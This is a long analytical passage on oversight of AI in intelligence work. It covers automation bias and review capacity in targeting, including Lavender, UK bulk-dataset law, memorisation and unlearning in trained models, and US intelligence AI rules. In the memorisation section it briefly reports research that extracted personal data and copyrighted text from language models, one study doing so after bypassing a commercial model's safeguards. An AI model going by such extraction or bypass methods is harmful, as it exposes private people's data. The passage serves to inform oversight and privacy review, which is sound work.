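Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast X-rays with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80 per cent of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Accuracy was lower with wrong suggestions even though the radiologists were professionals doing their own job and could see the full image. These figures don't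 establish how well the same radiologists would have done without suggestions.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a security task, identifying aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, and the researchers measured their knowledge of AI rather than assigning it. If the pattern holds for analysts, though, a short introductory course could make them trust a model more than they should.

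A language model can also give a fluent argument for its answer. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2023) had 80 online workers check factual claims using either a model's explanations or search results. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the group given explanations worked faster, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Having the model argue both for and against each claim reduced this problem but did not make people significantly more accurate than search results did. An analyst who reads a model's summary of why it selected someone is in a similar position. The summary may help the analyst find the underlying messages, but it does not replace reading them.

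### Is there time for a proper check?

A reviewer can test an agency's promise of human review with very little information:

analysts needed = results per day × minutes per proper check ÷ minutes each analyst can spend checking per day

If an agency has 20 analysts who can each spend six hours a day on checks, and a proper check takes 30 minutes, they can check 240 cases a day.

| Results per day | Minutes available for each with 20 analysts | Analysts needed for 30-minute checks |
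|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72 | 9 |
| 240 | 30 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 84 |
| 5,000 | 1.4 | 417 |

An agency with 1,000 results and 20 analysts has to hire people, raise the threshold and miss more targets, leave cases unread, or shorten the checks. Shortening the checks is the easiest to do without a formal decision. At 20 seconds a name, the 20 analysts could get through 21,600 cases a day.

In Gaza the army wanted more targets than the old procedures could produce. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites the army's figure of 15,000 targets attacked in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. That total includes buildings and targets that did not come from Lavender. Checking each target for an hour would have required about 54 analysts working eight-hour shifts, and checking each for a full day would have required about 430. The older process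 probably took much longer than an hour, because an officer had to cross-check evidence that a person was a senior militant, then find their home and work out when they were there.

Judging by B.'s own figures, a shortage of time seems to be only part of the explanation. Checking sixty names at 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes. B. could have spent eight minutes on each name over an eight-hour shift, although B. presumably had other work. According to Abraham, the officers stopped making fuller checks after deciding that the system was right most of the time. Ben Daniel argues that when officers approve thousands of targets in seconds each, one can learn very little from their signatures about who is being killed or why. If the officers' account is accurate, that follows from the arithmetic and doesn't depend on the essay's wider claims about Israel's intentions.

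### What rejection rates and planted cases reveal

An agency may offer its rejection rate as evidence that analysts are doing their job. Suppose they reject 2 per cent of a model's selections. Perhaps 2 per cent are wrong and the analysts catch them all. Or half are wrong and the analysts catch one in 25. Both produce the same figure, because the rejection rate, r, mixes the quality of the model with the quality of the check:

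r = (1 − π)c + πw

Here π is the model's precision, c is the share of incorrect selections that analysts reject, and w is the share of correct ones they reject. A high rejection rate is ambiguous too, since it could come from a bad model or from overly cautious analysts.

Review times give limited evidence of whether analysts check results properly. A 20-second approval shows that nobody read a long file, but an analyst who kept a case open for 20 minutes may not have been reading it. Logs of which records the analyst opened are better evidence. A reviewer can also compare analysts who receive cases at random. If one rejects 0.5 per cent and another 12 per cent, the difference probably comes from the analysts, because random assignment gave them similar cases.

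An agency can measure c directly by planting cases whose right answer is already known. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, using software that adds a fictitious weapon to the image of a real bag and then tells the screener whether they spotted it. An agency could mix 50 known non-targets into the queue to measure c, and some known targets to measure w. If analysts reject 10 of the 50 non-targets and none of the known targets, c is 20 per cent, so four-fifths of the errors are getting through. With a rejection rate of 2 per cent, the share of wrong selections is then 2 ÷ 20, or 10 per cent. With only 50 cases, however, the true value of c could be anywhere from about 11 to 33 per cent, which would put the share of wrong selections between 6 and 18 per cent.

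The planted cases must resemble the model's real mistakes. If someone had tested the check on Lavender's targets by planting women's names, the officers would have caught nearly all of them but still approved men who were carrying a militant's old phone. Analysts must also not be able to tell which cases are planted, and someone has to remove those cases before anyone acts on them.

Planting many wrong results can distort the test. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searching simulated luggage for tools missed 7 per cent of them when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. If analysts behave the same way, a test in which half of the results are wrong will make them look more vigilant than they are in ordinary work. Planting one or two wrong results in every hundred would be more realistic, although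 at 1,000 results a day it would take several days to collect 50.

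## May bulk personal data be used to train models under the UK's 2024 law?

UK law lets an intelligence service train a model on data about people it does not suspect, as long as the service has authority to hold the data and considers the use necessary and proportionate. It is less clear how much outside approval this requires, or what happens to the model when the service has to delete the data.

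### Part 7 and the case for changing it

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a bulk personal dataset is a set of personal data in which most of the people are not, and are unlikely to become, of interest to the intelligence services. The electoral roll is an example. MI5, MI6 and GCHQ had used bulk personal datasets for years before the government acknowledged it in 2015. In 2016 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that the secret arrangements in place before that acknowledgement had breached the right to privacy.

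Part 7 of the Act requires a warrant. A specific warrant covers one dataset, while a class warrant covers every dataset of a described kind, such as travel records. A Secretary of State and a Judicial Commissioner must approve either kind, as with an interception warrant. For health records, the Secretary of State must also judge the case exceptional and compelling.

According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), commissioners approved 89 of 90 class warrants that year and all 69 specific warrants. (A chart in the report appears to show 98 class warrants, so one of the figures may be an error.) The approval rate is weak evidence of how strict the commissioners are, because they can ask for clarification before deciding. They did so in 93 cases across all surveillance powers, and most of those applicants then supplied enough information or revised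 the application. The figures also don't show how many people the data covers, because one class warrant can cover many datasets.

Data that a service obtains by interception, by hacking or by acquiring communications records in bulk stays under the rules for the power used to obtain it, rather than Part 7. Part 7 would therefore not normally apply if GCHQ built a model like SKYNET from intercepted phone records. A Secretary of State can move such a dataset into Part 7 by a direction, which a Judicial Commissioner must approve. IPCO counted five of these directions in 2024 but recorded none as considered by a commissioner, perhaps because of how it compiled the figures.

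Part 7 required a warrant for a collection of news articles just as it did for a company's customer records. In 2023 the Home Office asked Lord Anderson, a barrister and former reviewer of terrorism legislation, to examine the case for changing the Act. The services argued that the requirement was a heavy burden on machine learning. Training a model to transcribe speech or translate takes very large collections of ordinary text and sound, which companies and universities can often download and use at once. In the *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (June 2023), Anderson accepted the case for change and recommended a lighter regime for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy.

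The comparison with universities is persuasive for podcasts and encyclopaedia articles, but less so for photographs and posts by private individuals, because an intelligence agency, unlike a university, can put people on a watchlist. Privacy International, Liberty and other campaign groups opposed the change while the bill was in Parliament, arguing that people keep some privacy in what they make public, especially when a state agency gathers it in bulk. Their argument has some support in *Rotaru v Romania* (2000), in which the European Court of Human Rights held that public information can fall within private life when the authorities systematically collect and store it.

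Parliament passed the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act in April 2024, and most of it took effect in October. The Act extended Part 7 warrants from six months to twelve and added Parts 7A and 7B. Campaigners remain unsatisfied, and Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* calls for outright bans on some uses of AI by intelligence agencies, especially in automated decision-making. The organisation's researchers think new AI tools may change surveillance as much as the public's use of the unencrypted internet did in the 1990s.

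### Which datasets qualify for Part 7A?

Part 7A applies when the nature of a dataset is such that the people in it "could have no, or only a low, reasonable expectation of privacy". Section 226A of the Act lists five factors for the decision, and the UK Government's *Bulk personal datasets* (2025), the code of practice for Part 7A, gives an example of each:

| Factor in section 226A | Example in the code |
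|---|---|
| The nature of the data | A public telephone directory |
| How far people made the data public themselves, or consented to its publication | Survey answers from participants who knew that the results would be published |
| For published data, how far editors controlled it or the publisher followed editorial standards | A collection of news articles |
| For public data, how widely people know about it | Data disclosed and discussed in legal proceedings |
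| How far people have already used the data in the public domain | A dataset that industry or academia has used widely, for example in data science |

A dataset can satisfy several of these factors and still not qualify, or satisfy none and qualify, because the decision-maker must consider all the circumstances, including the country the data comes from. The government points out that in some countries data about citizens' lives is routinely available in bulk on public forums, free or for a fee.

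The last two factors in the table have little to do with what the people in the data wanted. MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about 10 million photographs of some 100,000 people, became a standard resource for training face-recognition software before Microsoft withdrew it in 2019. Many of those people didn't know they were in it, but under section 226A its popularity with researchers would still count towards a low expectation of privacy. A stolen database that thousands of strangers had downloaded would also count as widely known, although the nature of the data might well outweigh that.

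The head of the service, or an official acting for them, grants each dataset an individual authorisation that lasts 12 months. No minister takes part. Normally a Judicial Commissioner must approve the authorisation first. However, the service can ask a commissioner to approve a category authorisation, which describes a type of dataset. The service can then add datasets of that type for 12 months without going back to a commissioner.

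| Route | Who authorises | What a Judicial Commissioner reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Part 7 warrant | Secretary of State | Necessity and proportionality |
| Part 7A, single dataset | Head of the service | Whether people have a low expectation of privacy, or none |
| Part 7A, dataset in an approved category | Head of the service | The description of the category, but not the dataset |
| Part 7A, urgent | Head of the service | The expectation of privacy, within three working days after the authorisation |

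The commissioner's review under Part 7A is narrow. The head of the service decides whether it is necessary and proportionate to keep the dataset, and the commissioner reviews only the conclusion about privacy. The commissioner applies the principles of judicial review, asking whether that conclusion was lawful and rational, not whether it was the best one. Proportionality still has some role, because the commissioner must also have regard to the Act's general privacy duties, including whether less intrusive means would do. If the commissioner refuses approval, the service can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to decide. If that fails too, it can still apply for a Part 7 warrant.

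### Does training make data less private?

The Home Office's draft code *Bulk Personal Datasets*, published for consultation in October 2024, stated that the planned use of a dataset may affect people's expectation of privacy, and gave "building and testing machine learning models" as an example. Some data that would not normally qualify for Part 7A might therefore do so if an intelligence service used it solely to develop capabilities.

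The government gave no reason for this, but a plausible one is that training a model on personal data can intrude on each person much less than letting analysts search the data by name. For example, GCHQ might train a model on 50,000 home videos that people have posted online, to transcribe a regional dialect better. No analyst would watch the videos or look up a speaker, and the finished model would turn speech into text.

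IPCO accepted only part of the passage. The Commissioner agreed that how data is used is relevant, but not that training a model necessarily indicates a low expectation of privacy. Depending on the model's purpose, training "might actually suggest the contrary".

GCHQ could use the same 50,000 videos to train a model that recognises faces, or one that guesses a speaker's religion. Someone who posts a video of a birthday party may accept that strangers will watch it but not expect it to help a security service pick faces out of a crowd. English privacy law also supports the Commissioner's reading. In *Murray v Express Newspapers* (2008), a case about a press photograph of a small child, the Court of Appeal listed the nature and purpose of an intrusion among the circumstances that affect whether someone has a reasonable expectation of privacy, and a purpose can count for or against that expectation.

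The government did not adopt the Commissioner's qualification. The final code of 6 June 2025 repeats the draft's sentences on machine learning word for word. The Commissioner submitted the 2024 report to the Prime Minister seven weeks later, and it reached Parliament in December, so the public learned of the disagreement only six months after the code came out. The disagreement still matters because the services must persuade a Judicial Commissioner whenever they want a new category.

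Shortly before Part 7A took effect, the services showed IPCO some draft applications for categories. IPCO raised concerns about how these defined the categories but did not publish the details. The Commissioner also wrote that any category for training would need "appropriate parameters". Sensible parameters would presumably specify the kinds of data and model, and separate models that process language from models that identify or assess people. A category called "data for machine learning" would cover both a transcription model and a face-recognition model.

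One paragraph of the code became stricter between the draft and the final version. In the draft, an application for a category had to explain why the privacy test applied to the data that the service would add. In the final code, it must explain this for the types of dataset concerned, considering all the circumstances and referring to the relevant factors in section 226A. This gives a commissioner more to review, though a service could still describe the types broadly.

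The code also allows a service to define a category by its use, such as research and capability development. The service can't then use datasets in that category for anything else without separate authorisation, which stops analysts from searching the home videos for a suspect. But the code contains no matching limit on models trained on those datasets. The service develops a model in order to run it on operational material, and what the model learned from the videos then helps to select people.

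IPCO can inspect all this afterwards. The services must record which datasets they hold in each category and which they have destroyed in the past 12 months, and the Secretary of State must report on the categories every year to the Intelligence and Security Committee. The code's list of required records does not include the models trained on each dataset, so an inspector who doubted whether a dataset qualified would have difficulty finding out which models had been trained on it.

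### Data that stays with a third party

Part 7B covers bulk personal datasets that a service examines on another organisation's systems without keeping them. It requires approval from both a Secretary of State and a Judicial Commissioner. The warrant requirement was due to start in April 2025.

IPCO saw two difficulties with access to datasets that a service does not hold. The service often knows little about such a dataset, so a commissioner may have to approve access without being sure what the data is or how much there is. Access is also hard to audit. In many cases an audit might be technically impossible, or highly undesirable because a trail on someone else's system could reveal whom the service was interested in. The service could log its own queries instead, which would protect its secrets but leave an inspector with no independent record to check the log against.

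Part 7B is harder to apply to training, for example if a service trained a model on a third party's computers and took away only the model. Under the Part 7A code, a service needs a further warrant or authorisation to keep data from a third party's dataset if the data it keeps is itself a bulk personal dataset. A model might count as one, depending on how much personal data remains inside it, but the code does not address this.

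### Does a duty to delete data cover the model?

Once a service no longer needs a Part 7A dataset for any authorised purpose, it must schedule "all copies, extracts and summaries" for destruction. Destruction means making access to the data impossible. A service can do this by putting the data out of analysts' reach, without physically destroying the hard drive. The UK Government's paragraphs on destruction do not mention trained models.

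A trained model looks much like a copy of a record if it can reproduce that record, but not if it has only learned grammar from a million records. Courts have reached different results on a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025 the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image-generating model was not an infringing copy of its training images, because it did not store them. A week later a Munich court held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that song lyrics memorised in a language model's parameters were copies. Neither court was interpreting the Investigatory Powers Act, and the results partly reflect different evidence about what each model could reproduce.

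The government could settle the matter by explicitly mentioning models in the code. Regulators elsewhere have explicitly addressed models in individual cases. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures, as well as pictures it should already have deleted.

Under Part 7A, an intelligence service will likely sometimes have to delete data it has already used to train a model. The government accepts that a very large dataset may contain a small amount of more private material, because nobody can check every record. If an analyst discovers such material, the service must stop using it and either delete it or seek a Part 7 warrant. Training may have finished months before the discovery, and if only software reads the dataset, the service may never discover the material.

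Urgent authorisations could cause the same problem within days. The code gives the example of a service that needs to identify a boat carrying smuggled weapons, or to develop the capability to do so quickly. If a commissioner later refuses approval, the service must stop as soon as possible, but what it has already done remains lawful. The code does not state whether the service may keep a model it trained before the refusal.

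Even ordinary files have proved hard to delete. In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal found that MI5 had held data unlawfully for years because it failed to review and delete material properly. Martin (2026), in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices, watchdog says*, described a similar finding in IPCO's annual report for 2025, published on 29 October 2026. GCHQ could not account for thousands of USB sticks, hard drives and other portable devices, some of which may hold data obtained under the Act. GCHQ called this a record-keeping problem and said it had acted on all of IPCO's recommendations. If some of those devices held training data, deleting the central copy would have left other copies in existence, whatever happened to the model.

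### How much of its training data does a model keep?

In March 2025, The Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel's Unit 8200 had built a language model from a vast collection of intercepted Palestinian phone calls and text messages. The unit wanted a model that understood spoken Arabic dialects and could answer questions about people under surveillance. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the journalists could not establish whether the unit had since used it. A former military technologist had told a conference that the project tried to gather all the Arabic data the state had ever held.

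In Britain, the rules on interception would govern such material, not Part 7A, but the technical problem would be the same. If a court ordered the unit to delete one family's calls, erasing the recordings would not change the model trained on them, which might still be able to supply the family's address.

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, throughout its training text. Most of what it learns is general, such as which words tend to follow one another. Sometimes it also learns a passage well enough to reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation. An extraction test looks for memorised passages by prompting the model and comparing its output with the training data.

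In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr, Wallace and colleagues had the model GPT-2 generate large amounts of text and picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorised. About 600 came from the training data, and some of these contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Later research by some of the same people found that memorisation increases with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appears in the data and the length of the prompt.

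Memorisation can be very uneven. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper and colleagues found that the largest models they tested had not memorised most books, but that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and Liang tested commercial products. Once they had bypassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards, it reproduced about 96 per cent of the same novel nearly word for word. They recovered about 4 per cent from GPT-4.1.

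An intercepted call probably appears in a dataset only once, unlike a famous novel, which appears on the internet many times, so most calls would be hard to recover word for word from a trained model. But names, addresses and forwarded messages may recur across hundreds of calls, and these are often the details that identify people.

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris and colleagues estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter (numerical setting). If that held for a model with 7 billion parameters, it could store about 25 billion bits, or 3 gigabytes. It could not keep most of a 300-gigabyte collection of text verbatim, since the collection is a hundred times as large as the model's capacity. This rough calculation doesn't show which parts the model would keep.

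A failed extraction test does not prove that a passage is absent, because a different prompt might have produced it. A membership-inference test checks only whether a given record was in the training data. The tester measures how well the model predicts the record, then compares the result with those from other models trained with and without it. If the model predicts the record unusually well, the record was probably in its training data.

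Testing whether a single record was in the training data works poorly on large language models. Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many comparison models to give the test a good chance of succeeding. In realistic conditions it still scored below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A reviewer more often needs to know whether a service used a whole dataset, which is easier to detect because small differences can be averaged over many records. Suppose records that were in the training data score, on average, 0.2 standard deviations higher than similar records that were not. That difference is almost useless for judging a single record. If the reviewer compares 1,000 records of each kind, the standard error of the difference is √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or about 0.045 standard deviations.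 The difference of 0.2 is about 4.5 standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce. The two groups must be comparable, because if one is older or covers different subjects, the test may detect that instead.

The test of what the model retained also requires the records themselves, so a service would have to run it before destroying the dataset. The service could also add invented records, known as canaries, to the data before training. They describe no real person, so a reviewer can keep them and use them to test later versions of the model.

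### Can a service remove data after training?

The surest way to remove a dataset's influence is to retrain the model from scratch without it. This may take minutes for a small model that scores phones, but for a large language model it can take months and cost millions of pounds, and the service must still have the rest of the training data.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed a way to remove data from a trained model with less computation than full retraining. The developer divides the data into, for example, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their outputs. To remove one record, the developer retrains only the model that used it, on about a twentieth of the data. If an expired dataset is spread across all 20 parts, every model must be retrained, so an intelligence service would do better to keep each dataset within one part. Models trained on less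 data may also perform worse.

Other methods adjust the finished model so that it stops producing the unwanted material. They require much less computing, but the material may remain in the model. Zhang and colleagues tested several of these methods in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025). When they stored the models' settings less precisely, a routine way to save memory, the share of supposedly forgotten knowledge that the models retained rose from an average of 21 per cent to 83 per cent. A reviewer who tested only the full-precision version would have greatly overestimated how well the removal had worked.

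Removing one person's data can expose another's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, Borkar and colleagues (2025) retrained models without some people's email addresses. They could then extract some other people's addresses that had not been extractable before. A service that deletes data on request would therefore need to test whether anyone's data can be extracted from the retrained model, not only the data it removed.

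A service can also limit in advance what the model learns from any one record. Differential privacy, the standard method, adds random noise during training. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results S, the training method M must satisfy:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With a small ε and a tiny δ, training is almost equally likely to produce a given model whether or not it includes the record. Google used this method with ε = 2 for VaultGemma, a language model it released in 2025. One training passage could make any given result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the allowance δ. Google's tests found no memorised passages, but the model performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The guarantee applied only to single passages of about a thousand word pieces, so someone whose name appears in 50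 intercepted calls would have much weaker protection. The method would also not remove the influence of a whole dataset whose authorisation had ended.

For temporary datasets, it may work better for a service to train its main model only on material it expects to keep, and to store what it learns from each temporary dataset in a small add-on file that modifies the main model. When the authorisation ends, the service would delete the file along with the data. This fails if engineers have meanwhile merged the add-on into the main model or used its outputs to train another model, so the service would need a record of every model that had drawn on the add-on.

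## What do US rules require of intelligence agencies' models?

US officials have asked about intelligence agencies' models since 2020, whereas the British government largely left trained models out of its code on bulk datasets. Most of the US guidance consists of questions that agencies answer for themselves, such as who tested a model, what data it learned from and which version produced a given result. The Biden administration added firmer rules in October 2024, including a list of prohibited uses. President Trump rescinded them in June 2026 and ordered a new policy by early September, but the government does not appear to have published it.

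### The principles of 2020

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the 18 members of the US intelligence community, including the NSA, the CIA and the FBI. In July 2020 it released AI ethics principles and a longer framework for applying them. C4ISRNET's *Intel community releases framework for ethically using artificial intelligence* (2020) described both as long-awaited.

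In ODNI's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*, the agencies commit themselves to six principles: obeying the law and respecting human dignity and rights, being transparent and accountable, reducing bias, tempering a machine's advice with human judgement, making systems secure and accurate, and drawing on outside research.

These commitments are broad and have exceptions. The agencies promise transparency to the public only "within the bounds of security". They promise human judgement especially where an action could deprive someone of constitutional rights, which foreigners abroad generally do not have. Someone like Ahmed Zaidan, the journalist whom SKYNET picked out in Pakistan, would have to rely on the vaguer promise to respect rights and dignity. ODNI adds that the principles are "general norms" and do not override any law or policy.

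### What does the ethics framework ask?

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020) contains 57 groups of questions under ten headings. The table gives examples from eight of them.

| Topic | Examples of what ODNI asks | What each agency decides |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Would a method without AI carry less risk? How would false positives and false negatives affect the people analysed? | How much risk to accept |
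| Human judgement | At what points must a person take part, and who is accountable? Could adding a person introduce new biases? | Whether anyone checks each result |
| Bias | Does the training data represent the data on which the AI will run? | How much bias to tolerate |
| Testing | What level of performance does this use need? Could the outputs create a feedback loop? | The test and the pass mark |
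| Versions | Could an auditor tell which version was running at any moment, and which data it drew on? | Where and how to keep the records |
| Documentation | What is the AI for, what is it not for, and where did its data come from? | The format, and how to share it |
| Explainability | How would staff respond to a reader of their intelligence who asks, "How do you know this?" | How much explanation is enough |
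| Periodic review | Is the training data still representative? How much drift is acceptable? | How often to check, and who does it |

ODNI wrote these questions for everyone who buys, builds or uses AI in the agencies, and wants developers, analysts, lawyers and privacy officers to work through them together. It calls the framework a guide and "not a checklist", and accepts that some of the ideas may not apply in every case. The framework does not require staff to send their answers to an outside body. A few sentences are firmer and require staff to test every system for accuracy before using it, and to decide in advance who will maintain it and eventually retire it.

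The questions show a reviewer what a careful agency ought to know. Suppose an inspector asks in December why an analyst received the phone that scored 0.87 in March. If the agency has kept the version records that ODNI describes, it can identify the model running at the time and the data behind it, and can perhaps rerun that model. Otherwise it may have only the current model, which might give the same phone 0.6.

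ODNI also asks which rules govern the storage and disposal of the AI itself. It doesn't answer the question, but an agency that did would at least know whether it had to delete a model when it deleted the data.

Agencies deliberately build models that favour some data, to concentrate on foreign targets and limit their use of Americans' information. ODNI's section on bias reserves the term "undesired bias" for bias that could make analysis unreliable, harm individuals or affect civil liberties such as freedom from undue intrusion on speech, religion, travel or privacy. SKYNET's reliance on travel patterns might therefore have needed a justification, although the NSA itself would have judged whether it was good enough.

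The framework sets no limits on errors. Suppose two agencies each build a model to find couriers among 55 million phones. One requires a false-alarm rate below one in 100,000 and retests monthly, while the other accepts one in 1,000 and retests every two years. The stricter agency would wrongly select at most about 550 phones and the other up to 55,000, yet both could have answered every question ODNI asks.

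Agencies also differ in how they use the questions. The FBI turned them into an approval procedure, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the DEA’s and FBI’s Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Once an FBI project moves beyond research, its team must submit a form covering the purpose, benefits, risks, effects on privacy and plans for monitoring. The bureau's AI Ethics Council, created in November 2021, meets the team and then votes on the project. If the council rejects it, the team must revise or drop it. The Drug Enforcement Administration's small intelligence office had only one AI tool, which summarised foreign public reporting on drugs, and relied on another agency to vet it.

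### What has Congress required?

Congress has given the 2020 principles some legal force. Under *50 USC 3334m*, the Director of National Intelligence must set AI policies that are consistent with the principles and framework "or any successor guidance". The policies must include minimum guidelines for evaluating models, including when to retrain or retire them, how to audit them and which documents an auditor should receive. They must also set minimum documentation requirements for models that agencies buy.

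These requirements bind the Director more than the agencies. Congress ordered minimum guidelines but let the Director decide their content, and it did not require outside auditors. The Director can also replace the principles. However, a president cannot repeal a statute by memorandum, so the mild 2020 guidance has a more secure legal basis than the stricter rules that followed it.

More recent legislation is mainly about adoption. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, summarises a provision that Congress enacted in December 2025. The provision requires agencies to track how their AI systems perform, and officials to identify systems that other agencies could reuse. Tracking matters more when systems are reused, because a model tested on one agency's data may do much worse on another's.

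### The limits of 2024 and their repeal

In an October 2024 national security memorandum, the White House (2024) predicted that general-purpose systems would take over work previously done by separate tools. A single language model might then translate messages, summarise reports and suggest people to investigate. The companion *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (White House, 2024) set rules for what agencies did with new and existing AI in national security systems.

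The framework prohibited some uses outright. Agencies could not profile or track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone, or infer people's emotions without a lawful and justified reason.

Other uses were allowed but counted as "high-impact". One was classifying a person as a known or suspected terrorist where this would inform decisions about their safety or liberty, so a system like SKYNET would probably have qualified. Agencies had to keep an inventory of high-impact uses and follow minimum practices for them. They had to weigh the risks against the benefits, test the system under realistic conditions, have it evaluated by people who had not built it, monitor it, and train its users not to rely on it too much.

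An agency could get around these rules by waiving a minimum practice that would seriously impede critical operations. The word "solely" also left room for a model that combined attendance at protests with travel and phone contacts, since it would not track people solely because they had protested.

President Trump replaced the 2024 memorandum on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds it "and associated guidance", a phrase that must cover the companion framework. The new memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and makes commanders and heads of agencies accountable for lawful use. It bars agencies from using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law. The 2024 list had gone further by prohibiting some uses, such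 as reading emotions, that existing law did not clearly forbid.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, objected that the new memorandum has no equivalent of the prohibited uses, high-impact uses and minimum practices set out in 2024. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the group also criticised a reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional protections also cover non-citizens in the United States.

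Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw more continuity than change. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, which he wrote with Nguyen, he pointed out that both administrations made human commanders responsible for how they use AI. His view does not necessarily conflict with EPIC's. The two administrations' general aims are similar, but a reviewer can no longer hold an agency to a list of steps it must take before using a high-impact model.

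The new policy might restore such a list. The memorandum gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to write rules for AI in national security systems that were as consistent as appropriate with those for civilian agencies. The civilian rules include a high-impact category and minimum practices. The administration may have issued the policy in classified form. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so reviewers with security clearance may know more than the public about which rules currently apply.

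### Is Directive 505 still in force?

ODNI signed *ICD 505, Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a binding directive for the intelligence agencies, three days before President Trump took office and about four weeks after Congress's deadline for the Director's AI policies. ODNI later made technical amendments to reflect Trump's orders on diversity and gender, which suggests that the administration was content to keep the rest, at least at first.

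Directive 505 is stricter than the 2020 framework. Each agency must appoint a chief AI officer, audit its AI periodically and keep an inventory of restricted uses and waivers. It must also list every model in a central registry that staff at other agencies can search, and report each waiver to the intelligence community's chief AI officer within three days. ODNI's civil liberties officer can then see the waiver. Analysts must be able to challenge and reject an AI system's recommendations.

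Most of these checks are internal. Agencies audit their own models, and the directive requires only that agency personnel be able to verify the results. The directive does not require agencies to send waivers to Congress or publish them.

The directive also makes "adherence" to ethics guidance, such as the 2020 framework, a minimum safeguard. But it is unclear how an agency can adhere to guidance written as questions. An agency that asks whether it needs a person to check each result, and decides that it doesn't, has arguably complied.

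ODNI was more precise than the British government in requiring each agency to decide whether a model could reveal or recreate classified data it has been exposed to. If it could, everything the model produces normally takes the highest classification of that data. The same test could apply to personal data, since a model that can reproduce a secret report may also be able to reproduce an innocent person's address. But for Americans' data, the directive only tells officials to write further guidance.

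The current status of Directive 505 is uncertain. ODNI issued it under statutes and Executive Order 12333, which the June 2026 memorandum leaves in place. But the directive takes its use restrictions and minimum practices from the 2024 framework, and its impact assessments also depend on it. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes the directive, but only on an archived website. By March 2026, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026), the office was already writing new policies and standards to speed up adoption. Most likely, the directive still applies but has lost some of its most important contents.

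### Models trained by someone else

Foundation models, large general-purpose models such as commercial language models, raise a different problem because a company has usually trained them on data the agency never saw. Under Executive Order 12333, each agency follows guidelines approved by the Attorney General on how to collect, keep and share information about "US persons", mainly citizens, permanent residents and American organisations. In *The Collection Fallacy*, Feldman (2026) asks how rules designed for databases can apply to systems that work differently.

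ODNI first addressed this in late 2024, with interim guidance written by lawyers from several agencies. According to *Interim Guidance on Foundation AI models issued by the Intelligence Community*, an agency acquires a model when it hosts or accesses it differently from the public. The NSA would therefore acquire a model by running a special copy on its own servers, but presumably not by letting an analyst use a free public chatbot. The guidance also covers prompts, outputs, changes to a model and data that an agency adds to it. AGORA's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024) lists lawful acquisition, safeguards for US persons' information and regular privacy reviews among the requirements.

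Feldman cites an article arguing that generative models do not store data in any traditional sense. That is a fair description of most training text, but the extraction experiments described earlier recovered phone numbers and almost an entire novel. An agency that assumed a purchased model contained no personal information would sometimes be wrong, and might be unable to check without the vendor's training data.

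The June 2026 memorandum may also have rescinded the interim guidance, depending on how broadly one reads "associated guidance". If so, the underlying rules on US persons' information would still apply, but agencies would again have to decide for themselves how to apply them to a language model.

### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

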